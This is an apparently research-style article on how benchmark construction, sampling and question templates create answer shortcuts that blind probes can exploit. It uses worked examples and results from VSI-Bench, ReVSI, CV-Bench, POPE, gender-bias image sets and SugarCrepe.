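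The definition assumes that both probes start from the same model and train on the same number of questions. Both then have the same zero-shot score, so the surplus equals the difference between their gains. What the probes learn about units, format and refusals also mostly cancels out, so the surplus measures patterns in the test more cleanly than the learnable gain alone.

### A worked example

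A hypothetical test has 300 questions with two options each, divided into equal thirds. In the first third, cue A points to the right option 80% of the time, both in the test and in the separate data. In the second third, cue B points to the right option 80% of the time in the test but only 50% of the time in the separate data, which is no better than chance. The last third has no cue.

| Questions | Right answers, separate-data probe | Right answers, within-test probe |
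|---|---|---|
| 100 with cue A | 80 | 80 |
| 100 with cue B | 50 | 80 |
| 100 with no cue | 50 | 50 |
| Total out of 300 | 180 (60%) | 210 (70%) |

The surplus is 10 points, all from cue B. A designer who ran only the separate-data probe would know that the test had a problem but would miss the half that comes from cue B.

Now suppose that cue B is right only 20% of the time elsewhere. The separate-data probe learns to choose the option that the cue points away from, which works well on its own training data. On the test, it gets only 20 of the 100 questions with cue B right. Its total is 80 + 20 + 50 = 150 out of 300, the same as guessing, while the within-test probe still scores 70%. The test looks clean although two thirds of its questions contain a strong cue. Feng and colleagues write that a failed blind baseline only shows that a dataset is "not broken in one specific way". Their own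 datasets hid the answer from the probe, whereas here the probe sees the cue but has learned to choose the opposite option.

A careful designer might still notice the pattern by scoring the three groups separately, which would give 80%, 20% and 50% instead of a single total of 50%. On two-option questions, 20% is as suspicious as 80% because it is equally far from chance. The designer might also test the probe on fresh questions from its own source, where it would score 70%. The drop to 50% on the test would show that the two sources differ. A designer who looks only at the test total would miss both signs.

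Both versions of the example leave out estimation error by assuming that each probe is trained on enough questions to learn the direction of every cue. A probe trained on few questions can get a direction wrong by chance, and the surplus then depends on the amount of training data.

To see the size of this effect, suppose that cue B is right 80% of the time in the test and 60% elsewhere. It points the same way in both, so with unlimited data there is no surplus. Each probe learns only whether the cue was right or wrong in most of its training examples, and answers accordingly. The table shows the expected score on test questions that contain the cue.

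| Training examples with the cue | Separate-data probe | Within-test probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.0% | 76.5% | 15.6 points |
| 25 | 70.8% | 80.0% | 9.2 points |
| Unlimited | 80% | 80% | 0 |

With five examples, a cue that is right 60% of the time misleads the probe almost a third of the time. So a probe trained on few examples can miss a weak bias in the separate data that a probe trained on more would detect. A measured surplus may therefore mean that the separate data lacks the pattern, or that it contains a faint version that would emerge with more training. In the second case, generating more questions could be enough to fix the problem.

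Unequal training sizes can also produce the opposite error. A designer with a question generator can train a separate-data probe on 100,000 questions, while a within-test probe on VSI-Bench can train on at most about 4,100. The separate-data probe may learn rare cues that the within-test probe cannot learn from so few questions, and its higher score could hide a real surplus that comes from other cues.

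### When the two sources come apart

A test set may differ from its training data by chance. Suppose the designers make one large pool of questions and draw the test from it at random. "Lamp" might be right for half of the desk questions in the pool but, by luck, for 30 of the 40 in the test. A within-test probe would score about 75% on those 40 questions, and a separate-data probe about 50%.

But "lamp" can also, by chance, be right exactly 20 times out of 40, and the within-test probe then tends to do worse than guessing, as in the earlier four-question test. These effects cancel when averaged over all the tests that the designers might have drawn. A probe trained on 4,000 randomly drawn test questions therefore has the same average accuracy on another test question as a probe trained on 4,000 other questions from the pool. The same holds for grouped folds if the designers draw whole rooms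 at random and both probes train on the same number of rooms.

Chance patterns can still matter for a particular test, because everyone uses the same released copy. But a benchmark contains many cues, and the effects of chance should largely cancel out across them. A large surplus on the whole test would therefore suggest a systematic difference between the sources. The most likely exceptions are benchmarks built from a few rooms or images, where one unusual room can affect dozens of questions.

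A test split can differ systematically from the training split because designers select its examples differently, perhaps preferring newer images, rarer objects or harder questions. Any such preference can change which answers go with which cues. In VQA-CP, this change is deliberate. Checking has a similar effect if reviewers delete questions only from the test split.

A benchmark may also have no training split. The designer must then generate one, as Brown and colleagues did for VSI-Bench, or borrow data from a similar benchmark, whose patterns may be quite different. If the questions were written by hand, there is no generator to rerun. In these cases a within-test probe is more practical, even if its surplus is small.

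*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) documents a cue that differs between the splits of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT). In this benchmark, a model reads an argument and chooses which of two statements, called warrants, makes its conclusion follow. Often the word "not" appears in only one of the two warrants. The paper defines the cue's coverage as the share of all questions where this happens, and its productivity as the share of those questions where the warrant containing "not" is correct.

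| Split | Coverage of "not" | Productivity of "not" | Score from "not" plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 66% | 65% | 59.9% |
| Test | 77% | 52% | 51.5% |

The last column is for a hypothetical model that follows "not" where it can and guesses elsewhere. This cue is nearly useless in the test set, but the paper notes that the data contains many others.

ARCT shows that a cue's reliability can shift by 13 points between splits of the same benchmark, which makes the worked example more plausible. This shift is less worrying, though, because the cue is weaker in the test set and "not" still favors the right warrant in both splits. A probe trained on separate data and one trained within the test set would therefore both follow the cue and score about 52% where it applies, so the within-test probe would gain no advantage from it. However, someone who tested a probe only within the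 training split could wrongly conclude that the test set is equally easy to exploit.

### The evidence from VSI-Bench

VSI-Bench allows a rough comparison because Brown and colleagues report a result of each kind. For the separate data, they made VSI-Train-10k, 10,000 questions generated by the same procedure as the benchmark. Yang and colleagues took VSI-Bench's videos from the validation splits of three collections of scanned indoor scenes (ScanNet, ScanNet++ and ARKitScenes), while VSI-Train-10k uses scenes from the training splits. The two sets therefore have similar questions about different rooms.

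Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, which takes both video and text as input, on these questions. They then scored it on VSI-Bench with and without the video. The scores are in percent.

| LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Change | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

Brown and colleagues present this as evidence of how readily such models pick up shortcuts, and the results without the video do show this. After fine-tuning, the model without the video scores 10.7 points above the 34.0% it would get by always giving the most frequent answer. They also infer that the model's improvement with the video comes from the same shortcuts. That is plausible but less certain, because the improvements with and without the video could be similar in size but come from different questions.

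TsT scored 42.7% on VSI-Bench, 2.0 points below the 44.7% scored by the model fine-tuned on other rooms. Its gain was also 0.9 points smaller, at 17.9 points compared with 18.8. By either measure, training on the test set revealed no more than training on other rooms did.

The same subtraction would have supported the claim in the first version of the paper, where TsT scored 56.4%, 11.7 points above the fine-tuned model. The revision lowered the TsT score and left the fine-tuning result unchanged, so the apparent surplus disappeared, but the revised paper still makes the claim.

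A surplus of −2.0 points does not refute the claim either, because the two results differ in almost everything a fair comparison would hold constant.

| | Separate-data result | Within-test result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaVA-Video-7B | Qwen2-7B |
| Training questions | 10,000 | About 4,100 per fold |
| VSI-Bench question types covered | Seven of eight | All eight |
| Input during training | Text and, apparently, video | Text only |
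| Blind score before training | 25.9% | 24.7% |
| Blind score after training | 44.7% | 42.7% |

The two models are more alike than their names suggest. LLaVA-Video-7B is built on a Qwen2 language model, and the models' blind scores before training are only 1.2 points apart. The difference in training data is more serious, because the separate-data model was trained on about 2.4 times as many questions. That could easily add a few points to its score and hide a surplus of that size.

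Other differences put the separate-data model at a disadvantage. Brown and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned model with and without video, so it apparently trained with video. A model trained that way may learn to use the video where one trained on text alone would have to memorize typical answers. Training it on text alone might have raised its blind score above 44.7% and made the surplus more negative.

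The question type missing from VSI-Train-10k is presumably route planning, which people annotated by hand for VSI-Bench. It accounts for 194 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, or 3.8%. Even if seeing examples made a within-test probe 20 points better on route planning, its overall score would rise by only 0.8 points.

Scoring could matter more. Brown and colleagues scored the fine-tuned model after converting number words and units to a standard form, and averaged the results over questions. Averaging over question types instead would have raised the weight of route planning from 3.8% to 12.5% and lowered that of object size from 18.6% to 12.5%. On MMMU, the revised paper reports a learnable gain of −0.7 or +5.4 points, depending on the rule used to read and score answers. This six-point change is three times the difference between the two probes on VSI-Bench, and it makes the absence of a gain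 on MMMU less certain than the main result suggests.

A less direct comparison also suggests that the two kinds of probe find much the same patterns here. Brown and colleagues made a smaller version of VSI-Bench by removing 2,768 questions, guided by the bias scores of their random forest. Because they report LLaVA-Video-7B's blind scores on the full set and on the 2,362 questions they kept, one can work out its scores on the questions they removed:

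| Blind LLaVA-Video-7B | On removed questions | On kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.8% | 20.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 55.5% | 32.0% |
| Change | +24.8 | +11.8 |

Training on other rooms helped about twice as much on the questions that the pruning removed as on those it kept. There would be no reason to expect this if the forest had mainly found patterns peculiar to the test set. Some of the difference may come from the mix of question types, since the pruning removed 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions and only 2% of the easy ones. But the most natural explanation seems to be that the two kinds of probe overlap substantially.

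VSI-Bench also probably has few patterns that VSI-Train-10k lacks. The questions in both come from the same templates, applied to rooms from the same three collections. The known differences are modest. Yang and colleagues put the test through repeated human review, which Brown and colleagues do not mention doing for VSI-Train-10k. Corrections to a template or generation rule would carry over to later questions made with the same procedure, while deleting an individual question would change only the test. A benchmark with a heavily filtered test set would be a harder test of the claim.

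### A matched experiment

A direct test would give both probes the same starting model, input type and amount of training, so that only the source of the training questions differed. On VSI-Bench, both probes could start from Qwen2-7B and take only text as input. Dropping route planning would leave 4,936 questions, so five-fold cross-validation would train the within-test probe on about 3,950 at a time. The separate-data probe would train on the same number of questions from VSI-Train-10k, with the same number of each type.

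The two probes' training sets should also cover the same number of rooms. VSI-Bench has 288 videos, so the four folds used for training contain about 230. Training on questions from a thousand different rooms would help the separate-data probe learn typical sizes and layouts, even if the number of questions was the same. For each of the five folds, the experimenter would train one probe of each kind and test both on the same held-out questions. The surplus is then the average difference between their scores on these questions.

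Grouped folds are especially important here because a leak between folds affects only the within-test probe, so it directly changes the surplus. A leak can even lower the score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of probe, which reads a language model's internal activity instead of a question's text. Its data come in pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in training and the other in the test, the probe scored 24.4% at one layer of the model. Keeping pairs together raised this to 56%. With the random split, the probe had apparently matched each test example to its twin in the training data and predicted the twin's label, which was always wrong for the test example.

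Spatial benchmarks can contain similar pairs. One question may ask whether the chair is left or right of the table, and another whether the table is left or right of the chair. If the two questions are in different folds, a probe that treats both orders as the same cue will learn the wrong answer. Another probe might get the second question right by reversing the answer to the first. Splitting the pair could therefore raise or lower the surplus.

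Scoring each probe on both sources would show what kind of difference causes a surplus. The next table applies this to the 300-question example, assuming the separate data is also split into equal thirds.

| Trained on | Scored on | If cue B is right 50% elsewhere | If cue B is right 20% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Separate data | 60% | 70% |
| Separate data | Test set | 60% | 50% |
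| Test set | Separate data | 60% | 50% |
| Test set | Test set | 70% | 70% |

If cue B is absent from the other data, the probe trained and scored on the test set does better than the others. If the cue is reversed there, each probe does well on the source it was trained on and fails on the other.

A probe's scores on different sources can be hard to compare, though, because one source may simply be easier. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on several inference datasets and scored them on one another's. Its SNLI-trained classifier, which used the fifty most informative words, did better on hypotheses written by GPT-4 than on SNLI's own evaluation set. This is presumably because GPT-4 uses the same give-away words more consistently than people do. The surplus therefore compares two probes on the same test set.

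The same paper's results are a reason to repeat the experiment at several training sizes. Using only ten words, its classifiers for the machine-written datasets all exceeded 60% accuracy, while the one for SNLI barely beat the majority-class baseline. SNLI's cues are spread over many more words, so a probe probably needs more examples to learn them. If the surplus shrinks steadily as both training sets grow, the separate data probably contains weak versions of the same cues. If it levels off, that is better evidence of a pattern the separate data lacks.

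To judge whether a surplus could be due to chance, the experimenter could pool the rooms from both sources and randomly split them into a new "test set" and a new "separate" set of the original sizes. Repeating the experiment on many such splits would show how large a surplus arises when the two sources are interchangeable. The p-value comes from the formula that Ojala and Garriga use for shuffled labels. With a language model, a hundred splits would take about 67 hours, twice as long as a hundred label shuffles, because each surplus requires both kinds of probe. The random forest would be much faster.

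The experiment also needs a known positive case, because a null result could otherwise mean that the probes were too weak to find anything. The experimenter could plant a cue by deleting questions. Suppose 200 two-option questions in the test offer "lamp" as an option, and it is right in 100 of them. Deleting 75 of the questions where it is wrong leaves 125, and "lamp" is right in 80% of those. The separate data stays unchanged. If the within-test probe then shows no surplus on these questions, it would be unwise to trust a null result on the original test.

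Finally, the questions that only the within-test probe gets right are worth reading individually. Some will be there by luck, but a test-set-specific shortcut should show up as many questions with something in common. One could also check whether existing models do unusually well on these questions. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) made a similar check on nineteen benchmarks, using classifiers that saw only single words and word pairs. It used results from forty-four language models to compare performance on the questions those classifiers got right and the ones they got wrong. The same comparison here would help show whether a pattern that only a within-test probe can find affects published benchmark scores.

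## Patterns created by sampling

Benchmark makers decide which images to use, which objects to ask about and how many questions to keep. Any of these decisions can link an answer to a cue in the text.

### Uneven coverage

*ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilds VSI-Bench with corrected labels and more evenly spread answers, reports that 53% of the original benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". One likely cause is that Yang and colleagues tried to make the questions harder by leaving out any kind of object that appears only once in a room. Most kinds of object appear in small numbers, so two is the most common count left.

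Always answering "2" to the counting questions scores 62.1%. That answer is exactly right 53% of the time, so the other nine points must come from partial credit. A guess of 2 earns 0.4 when the true count is 3, because it is off by a third, and nothing when the count is 4 or more. About 23% of the answers must therefore be "3", so roughly three quarters of the counting questions have the answer "2" or "3".

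VSI-Train-10k presumably shares this bias, because Brown and colleagues generated it with the same procedure, and a probe trained on its questions would also learn to answer "2". *ReVSI* hints at what such training does. In one experiment, it removed every frame that showed the object in question, so the right answer was always 0. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 0 on 55.8% of these questions, while VST-7B, a version of it fine-tuned for spatial reasoning, did so on 1.1%. *ReVSI* attributes this to noisy training data and a disregard for the video. A simpler explanation may be that most such models learn from data made the way VSI-Bench was, in which 0 is never the right answer.

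Uneven coverage can also make a test harder. Most answers to VSI-Bench's questions about the distance between two objects are under two meters, and the scoring rule is strict at short range because it uses relative error. A guess that is 50 cm off scores zero if the true distance is 0.8 m, but 0.8 points if it is 4 m. *ReVSI* dropped distances below one meter and added longer ones, and most models' scores rose. The score for always giving the most frequent answer also rose, from 32.0% to 40.1%.

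### Books and bookcases

CV-Bench has questions that ask which of two objects in a picture is closer to the camera. Brown and colleagues found that books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and that a bookcase is the closer object in none of 42. If each object were equally likely to be closer, the number of times k that it is closer in n questions would average n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The distance from an even split, in standard deviations, is

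z = (k − n/2) / (√n/2)

The z-score is (60 − 32)/4 = 7.0 for books and (0 − 21)/3.24 = −6.5 for bookcases. Brown and colleagues looked at many objects, so some would be lopsided by chance, but chance would almost never produce z-scores this far from zero.

These values rely on the questions being independent, and questions about the same photograph may not be. Suppose the 64 questions about books came from 16 photographs, with four questions each, and books were closer in every question about 15 of the photographs and in none about the remaining one. There would be only 16 independent observations, and z would fall to (15 − 8)/2 = 3.5. The two tallies may also overlap, since a question that compares books with a bookcase counts toward both.

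Even a z of 7 isn't evidence for any particular cause. Bookcases usually stand against walls, so in most rooms the other object really is closer to the camera. The source images could also be unusual, for example if many of them show books on a table in the foreground. Or the rule for selecting questions could be responsible. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in depth would discard cases where a bookcase is barely in front of something else, exaggerating an existing tendency.

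To separate these explanations, a designer could count how often books are closer in all the pairs from the source images that the questions could have used. If the split is about even, the selection rule created the pattern. If it is as lopsided as in the questions, the designer could repeat the count on photographs from another collection.

The cause also affects whether a separate-data probe would find the pattern. The probe should find it if people tend to put bookcases against walls, but might miss it if the designers applied the selection rule only to the test split.

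### Accidents in a small set

Fair sampling also produces lopsided counts when there are few questions. Suppose a benchmark asks whether objects are on the left or the right, 20 of its questions mention a piano, and each answer is equally likely. The chance that the answers split at least 15 to 5, in either direction, is

2 × [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 43,400 / 1,048,576 ≈ 4.1%

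where C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 questions out of 20. If 200 words each appear in 20 questions, about eight of them will have a split like this by luck. Some questions will contain several of the words, but that does not change the expected number.

If "left" is the correct answer to 15 of the 20 piano questions, a within-test probe can use this imbalance. Suppose it predicts whichever answer is more common among the other 19 questions. "Left" outnumbers "right" by 14 to 5 when the held-out answer is "left", and by 15 to 4 when it is "right". The probe therefore always predicts "left" and scores 15 out of 20, or 75%.

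With a 10 to 10 split it scores 0%, as in the earlier four-question test, because holding out either answer leaves the other in the majority. This split has a probability of 17.6%. Among the 200 words, about 35 would score 0%, eight would score 75% or more, and the rest would score between 55% and 70%. The average score over all possible splits is exactly 50%.

The piano pattern still exists in the released test. Anyone who answers "left" whenever a question mentions a piano will get 15 out of 20 right every time. If the designers drew 20 new piano questions from the same source, answering "left" would be correct for 10 of them on average.

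Given these numbers, a designer should be cautious about a list of the most lopsided words. If 30 of the 200 words had a split of at least 15 to 5, that would be about 22 more than luck would produce on average, but the designer would not know which 22. A more extreme split is better evidence. Luck would produce a split of at least 18 to 2 for an average of 0.08 of the 200 words, or one word in every twelve such tests. Larger samples also help, because the standard deviation of the share of "left" answers is 1/(2√n), which is 11 percentage points for 20 questions and 3.5 for 200.

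Lopsided splits arise by chance much more often when questions come in clusters. Suppose the 20 piano questions come from five rooms, with four questions per room, and all questions about a room have the same answer. The split is at least 15 to 5 whenever four or five rooms have the same answer, which happens with probability 12/32, or 37.5%. If all 200 words were clustered this way, about 75 would look suspicious instead of eight.

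### Several questions from one scene

VSI-Bench has about 18 questions per video. Yang and colleagues limited the number of questions of each type per scene so that no scene would dominate, but most scenes still have several.

Appearance-order questions show how this can help a blind probe. They name four kinds of object and ask in which order they first appear in the video. Suppose one question about a video involves a printer, a microwave, a guitar and a sofa, and another involves the first three and a door. Few rooms contain a printer, a microwave and a guitar, so these words nearly identify the video. A probe trained on the first question can reuse the order of those three objects to answer the second. With five random folds, the first question will be in the training data about four times out of five when the second is tested.

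Grouped folds prevent this. Brown and colleagues used random folds for their main results but also report results for grouped folds. The table shows the results in percent and the gain in percentage points.

| | Random folds | Grouped folds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, random-forest score | 43.0 | 38.8 | −4.2 |
| VSI-Bench, language-model gain | 17.9 | 17.0 | −0.9 |
| CV-Bench, random-forest score | 56.1 | 55.7 | −0.4 |

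On VSI-Bench, grouping cuts the forest's lead over the 34.0% baseline from 9.0 points to 4.8, so nearly half of that lead depended on having seen other questions about the same rooms. Most of this 4.2-point drop came from appearance-order questions, which make up only 12% of the test, so the forest's score on them must have fallen by at least 17 points. Patterns in object sizes and counts remained after grouping, as one would expect, since a bed, for example, is about the same length in any room.

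The language model lost much less, possibly because the forest receives features that record how often one object came before another in the training folds. The language model would have to learn these frequencies from a single pass over the questions.

Grouping would also lower the language-model probe's score relative to the model fine-tuned on other rooms, from 2.0 points below it with random folds to about 3.0 points below. This makes a surplus from training on the test set a little harder to find.

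The small change on CV-Bench suggests that shared images contribute little to the forest's score there. The 64 questions about books may still not be independent of each other.

Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of score. The grouped score better measures how well a blind model could do using patterns that hold across rooms. The difference between the two scores comes from facts about particular rooms, which a model could use only if it had learned the answers to other questions about the same rooms.

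### Effects on rankings

*ReVSI* suggests that an uneven sample raises some models' scores more than others, which can change their ranking. It reintroduced some objects that appear only once and added questions that ask for the total of two kinds of object. The table compares counting scores, in percent, on the two benchmarks. The last column gives the share of 997 questions that the model answered with 0 when the video was completely black.

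| | VSI-Bench | ReVSI | Answered 0 on black video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 62.1 | 52.2 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 60.1 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 56.2 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0 | 46.9 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.9 | 43.8 | 1.2 |

On VSI-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro counted worse than a program that always outputs "2", and the two open models were far ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. On *ReVSI* the order is reversed. This also changed the overall ranking of the models without spatial fine-tuning. Qwen3-VL-32B was first on VSI-Bench, with 61.8% to Gemini 3 Pro's 60.5%, but on *ReVSI* it scored 53.3% to Gemini 3 Pro's 60.9%.

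InternVL3.5 consistently answered "2" to a black video, which suggests that it defaults to an answer that scores well on VSI-Bench. Such a default can't fully explain the lower scores on *ReVSI*, because Qwen3-VL-32B always answered 0 to the black video and its counting score still fell by 27 points. *ReVSI* also corrected wrong labels and matched each answer to the frames the model received, so its results do not isolate the effect of the answer distribution.

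One could instead keep VSI-Bench's questions and change their weights. *Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score of this kind, called FN-VSI, where FN stands for factor-normalized. It first estimates how much a model's score depends on things the benchmark isn't meant to test, such as the collection a video came from, the kind of object, the value of the correct answer, and low-level visual properties of the video. The estimate uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

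I(F; S) = Σ p(f, s) log [ p(f, s) / (p(f) p(s)) ]

Here F is the factor, S is the score, and the sum runs over all their possible values. The sum is zero when F and S are unrelated. The method compares it with the conditional version, which measures how much knowing F still helps predict S once the other factors are known. For example, models might seem to do worse on videos from one collection only because its rooms are larger. Among rooms of the same size, the collection would then make no difference, and the method would class it as a surface correlate. The method identified two strong direct contributors, the answer's value and the kind of object, while several other factors lost their apparent effect after conditioning.

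FN-VSI then reweights the questions to neutralize the direct contributors, and reports that this substantially changes the models' ranking. As a hypothetical example, model A answers 90% of the counting questions correctly when the answer is "2" and 30% otherwise, while model B answers 60% correctly in both cases. If "2" is the answer to 53% of the questions, A leads 61.8% to 60%. If the reweighting reduces those questions to a fifth of the total weight, A falls to 42% and B stays at 60%.

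However, the correct answer's value can affect a model's score even if the model uses no shortcut. Seven chairs are harder to count than two, even for a model that looks at every frame, and the scoring rule is stricter at short distances. Reweighting corrects the ranking for the mix of questions in the test, but a change in rank doesn't show that a model had been exploiting that mix. Reweighting also gives rare answers more influence, so if only a few questions have a given answer, luck on those questions can change a model's rank.

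### When balanced totals are not enough

Balancing the correct answers in a benchmark limits how well a model can score by always giving the same answer. *Seeing without Looking* illustrates this with 300 yes-or-no questions from POPE, a benchmark on whether a given object is in a picture. The correct answer is "yes" for 149 of them. When the researchers replaced the pictures with black images, four of the seven models tested answered "no" every time and scored 50.3%, compared with 94% to 97% with the real pictures. If four fifths of the correct answers had been "no", the same responses would have scored 80%.

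But answers that are balanced overall can still be imbalanced within groups of questions. If the answer were "yes" for all ten questions about chairs and "no" for all ten about toasters, a blind model that had learned the pattern would get all 20 right. None of the seven models had trained on POPE's questions for this test, so their scores don't show whether POPE contains such patterns.

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), found imbalances of this kind in four sets of photographs that researchers use to test whether models treat men and women differently. They sampled equal numbers of men and women from each set, then trained classifiers to predict a person's gender from a single aspect of the picture. One classifier received only an 8 × 8 grid of colors, another only the brightness, a third only a list of the objects present, and the last only the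 background with the person blacked out. They trained on 80% of the pictures, used 10% to decide when to stop, and tested on the rest. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, in percent. Guessing would get 50%.

| Photographs | Color | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| FACET | 57.0 | 49.9 | 70.6 | 62.1 |
| MIAP | 57.5 | 51.7 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
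| PHASE | 68.0 | 60.1 | 81.3 | 66.3 |

These within-test probes use part of an image instead of a question's text. They show that including equal numbers of men and women does not make the rest of the photographs alike. The object lists probably overstate the problem, though, because they can include clothing, such as the skirt listed with a tennis racket in the paper's example.

To see whether these differences affect the benchmarks' results, Hirota and colleagues altered the pictures and measured the models again. For models that answer questions, they asked things like "Is this person selfish?" and took the bias to be the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. If M is the bias on the original pictures and M′ the bias on the altered ones, the change is

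Δ = 100 × |(M − M′)/M|

Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the measured bias of one model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, by an average of 20.1% across the four sets. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 166% on COCO-gender. Changing the brightness, which is barely related to gender in three of the sets, mostly had an effect of less than 10%. Model rankings also changed. On FACET, blacking out objects moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased.

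The researchers conclude that current tests measure responses to these other features more than gender bias. The direction of the effect is convincing, but the size of individual changes is hard to interpret. Because Δ is relative, it becomes very large when the original bias is small. The researchers excluded cases below 0.005, but a move from 0.010 to 0.027 is still a 170% change. The changes also don't grow steadily as more objects are removed. For Qwen2-VL on FACET, blacking out 10%, 20% and 30% of the objects changed the measured bias by 41%, 2% and 69%. Something other than the number of missing objects must be contributing, and some of the variation may be noise.

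Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a set of photographs without such correlations, because nobody can label and balance every feature. They recommend reporting each bias score with its average Δ, and would trust a bias of 0.05 with a Δ of 10% more than one of 0.03 with a Δ of 50%. They also suggest combining the two as bias × (1 + αΔ), where α sets how much stability counts. With α = 1, this gives 0.055 for the first model and 0.045 for the second, so the less stable model still looks better. The combined score agrees with their judgment only if α is greater than 2.

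## Patterns created by question templates and machine-written options

A question template is a sentence with slots that a program fills in. VSI-Bench's object-size template has one slot, for the name of the object whose longest dimension the model must give in centimeters. The rest of the wording never changes, so a blind probe can use only the name. That is often enough, because the same names recur across questions. *ReVSI* counts 65 object labels in VSI-Bench, so the benchmark's 953 object-size questions average about 15 per label, or more if some labels never appear in them.

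The number of object slots in a template affects how much a probe can learn. The room-size template has none, so all 288 questions read alike and a probe can only give them all the same answer. The absolute-distance template has two, and 65 labels make 2,080 possible pairs. With only 834 questions, most pairs have few or no examples. Templates with one slot are the easiest for a probe, because the object's name narrows down the answer and there are still plenty of examples of each object.

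### Typical sizes

The random forest that scored 61.4% on the object-size questions received six features: the object's name and five statistics about its category. Brown and colleagues report that one statistic, the mean of the logarithms of the category's sizes, has a Gini importance of 0.968. Gini importance is a feature's share of the total reduction in error that the forest achieves by splitting the data, so the other five features together account for less than 4% of that reduction.

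The mean log size records a category's typical size. For two lamps of 40 and 90 cm, it corresponds to the geometric mean, √(40 × 90) = 60 cm. The forest in effect learned a table of these typical sizes. Most categories have their own mean, so the mean identifies the category about as well as the object's name does, and it also lets the forest sort categories from small to large. An importance of 0.968 therefore doesn't imply that the name is useless.

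Such a table works well when objects differ much more between categories than within them. The variance of the sizes divides into two parts:

Var(size) = E[Var(size | name)] + Var(E[size | name])

The first part is the average variance within a category, which a probe can't predict from the name. The second is the variance between the categories' averages, which it can learn. Suppose half the questions are about kettles, which average 23.8 cm with a standard deviation of 1.5, and half are about dishwashers, which average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4. The variance within categories is (1.5² + 3.4²)/2 = 6.9, and between them it is 33.3² = 1,109, so the name accounts for 99% of the total. For an equal mix of ceiling lights (71.8 cm, standard deviation 55.8) and radiators (146.3 cm, standard deviation 110.4), the name accounts for only 15%.

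The benchmark's scores reflect this difference. If dishwasher sizes follow a normal distribution, answering 90.4 cm every time earns about 98% of the maximum score. If ceiling light sizes follow a log-normal distribution, as room sizes in VSI-Bench roughly do, answering their geometric mean of about 57 cm every time earns about 32%, hardly better than the 29.9% from giving one answer for every object in the test.

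A language model can already state many of these sizes correctly, so it should have less to learn from the test. Some evidence supports this. Brown and colleagues used their language-model probe to choose 200 questions for removal, ranking them by how much training had improved the probe's answers. Only about four were object-size questions, although these make up 18.6% of the benchmark. But the scoring rule could also explain this result. A probe that learns to answer "2" to counting questions can go from no credit to full credit on many of them, while an answer to a typical size question must be within 5% of the true value to get full credit.

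Some of the measured variation also comes from label errors. VSI-Bench took its object sizes from noisy 3D scans, and *ReVSI* found physically implausible heights in its door and window labels. Random errors make a category look harder to guess than it is. Consistent errors are worse because a blind probe can learn them. If the scans regularly cut off the tops of windows, for example, a probe that learned the shortened heights could outscore a model that measured the windows correctly.

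*ReVSI* replaced these sizes with measurements from hand-drawn boxes. It also dropped categories of nearly fixed size, such as beds, and for others, such as refrigerators, it chose more unusual examples. Even so, several models, including InternVL3.5, scored surprisingly well on its object-size questions when every frame of the video was black.

### When a template pattern is specific to the test

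Typical object sizes are a strong shortcut on VSI-Bench, but probably not one specific to the test set, since a probe trained on the separate VSI-Train-10k data could learn much the same sizes. A template shortcut can be specific to the test set only if the training data came from a different template, or from the same template with a different rule for filling the slots. Even a different template may not be enough, because a probe trained on a rewording of "How long is the bed?" would still learn the typical length of beds.

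Patterns that come from a template or rule and have no basis in the world are therefore the most likely to be specific to a test. To identify them, a designer needs separate data for comparison, but Brown and colleagues note that most benchmarks for multimodal models come with only a test set. That leaves the within-test probe, which can detect a pattern but can't show whether it has a basis in the world.

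### Captions altered by rule

Rules for altering text can create such patterns, as in benchmarks that ask a model to match captions to images. These benchmarks test whether the model understands how the parts of a scene relate to each other, for example that a girl in white is facing a man in black and not the reverse. The model sees an image with a correct caption and an altered one, and has to pick the correct one. In early benchmarks, a rule-based program altered the caption by replacing a word, swapping two words, shuffling the whole sentence or inserting "not".

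Machine-written wrong captions often read badly. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cite "The grass is eating the horse" and olives "inside a plate". They tested two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar, on benchmarks with such captions. Choosing the caption with the higher rating beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks, even though CLIP models also use the image, scoring how well a caption fits it.

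Hsieh and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps show when training data reveals a rule's patterns. They rebuilt the altered captions using COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, and fine-tuned a CLIP model to reject captions altered by one rule. Then they tested it on captions altered by each rule. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would get 50%.

| Altered captions in training | Test: word replaced | Test: words swapped | Test: "not" added | Test: words shuffled |
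|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 63.0 |
| Word replaced | 94.5 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| Words swapped | 82.9 | 94.5 | 77.6 | 87.0 |
| "Not" added | 77.2 | 68.9 | 99.5 | 64.3 |

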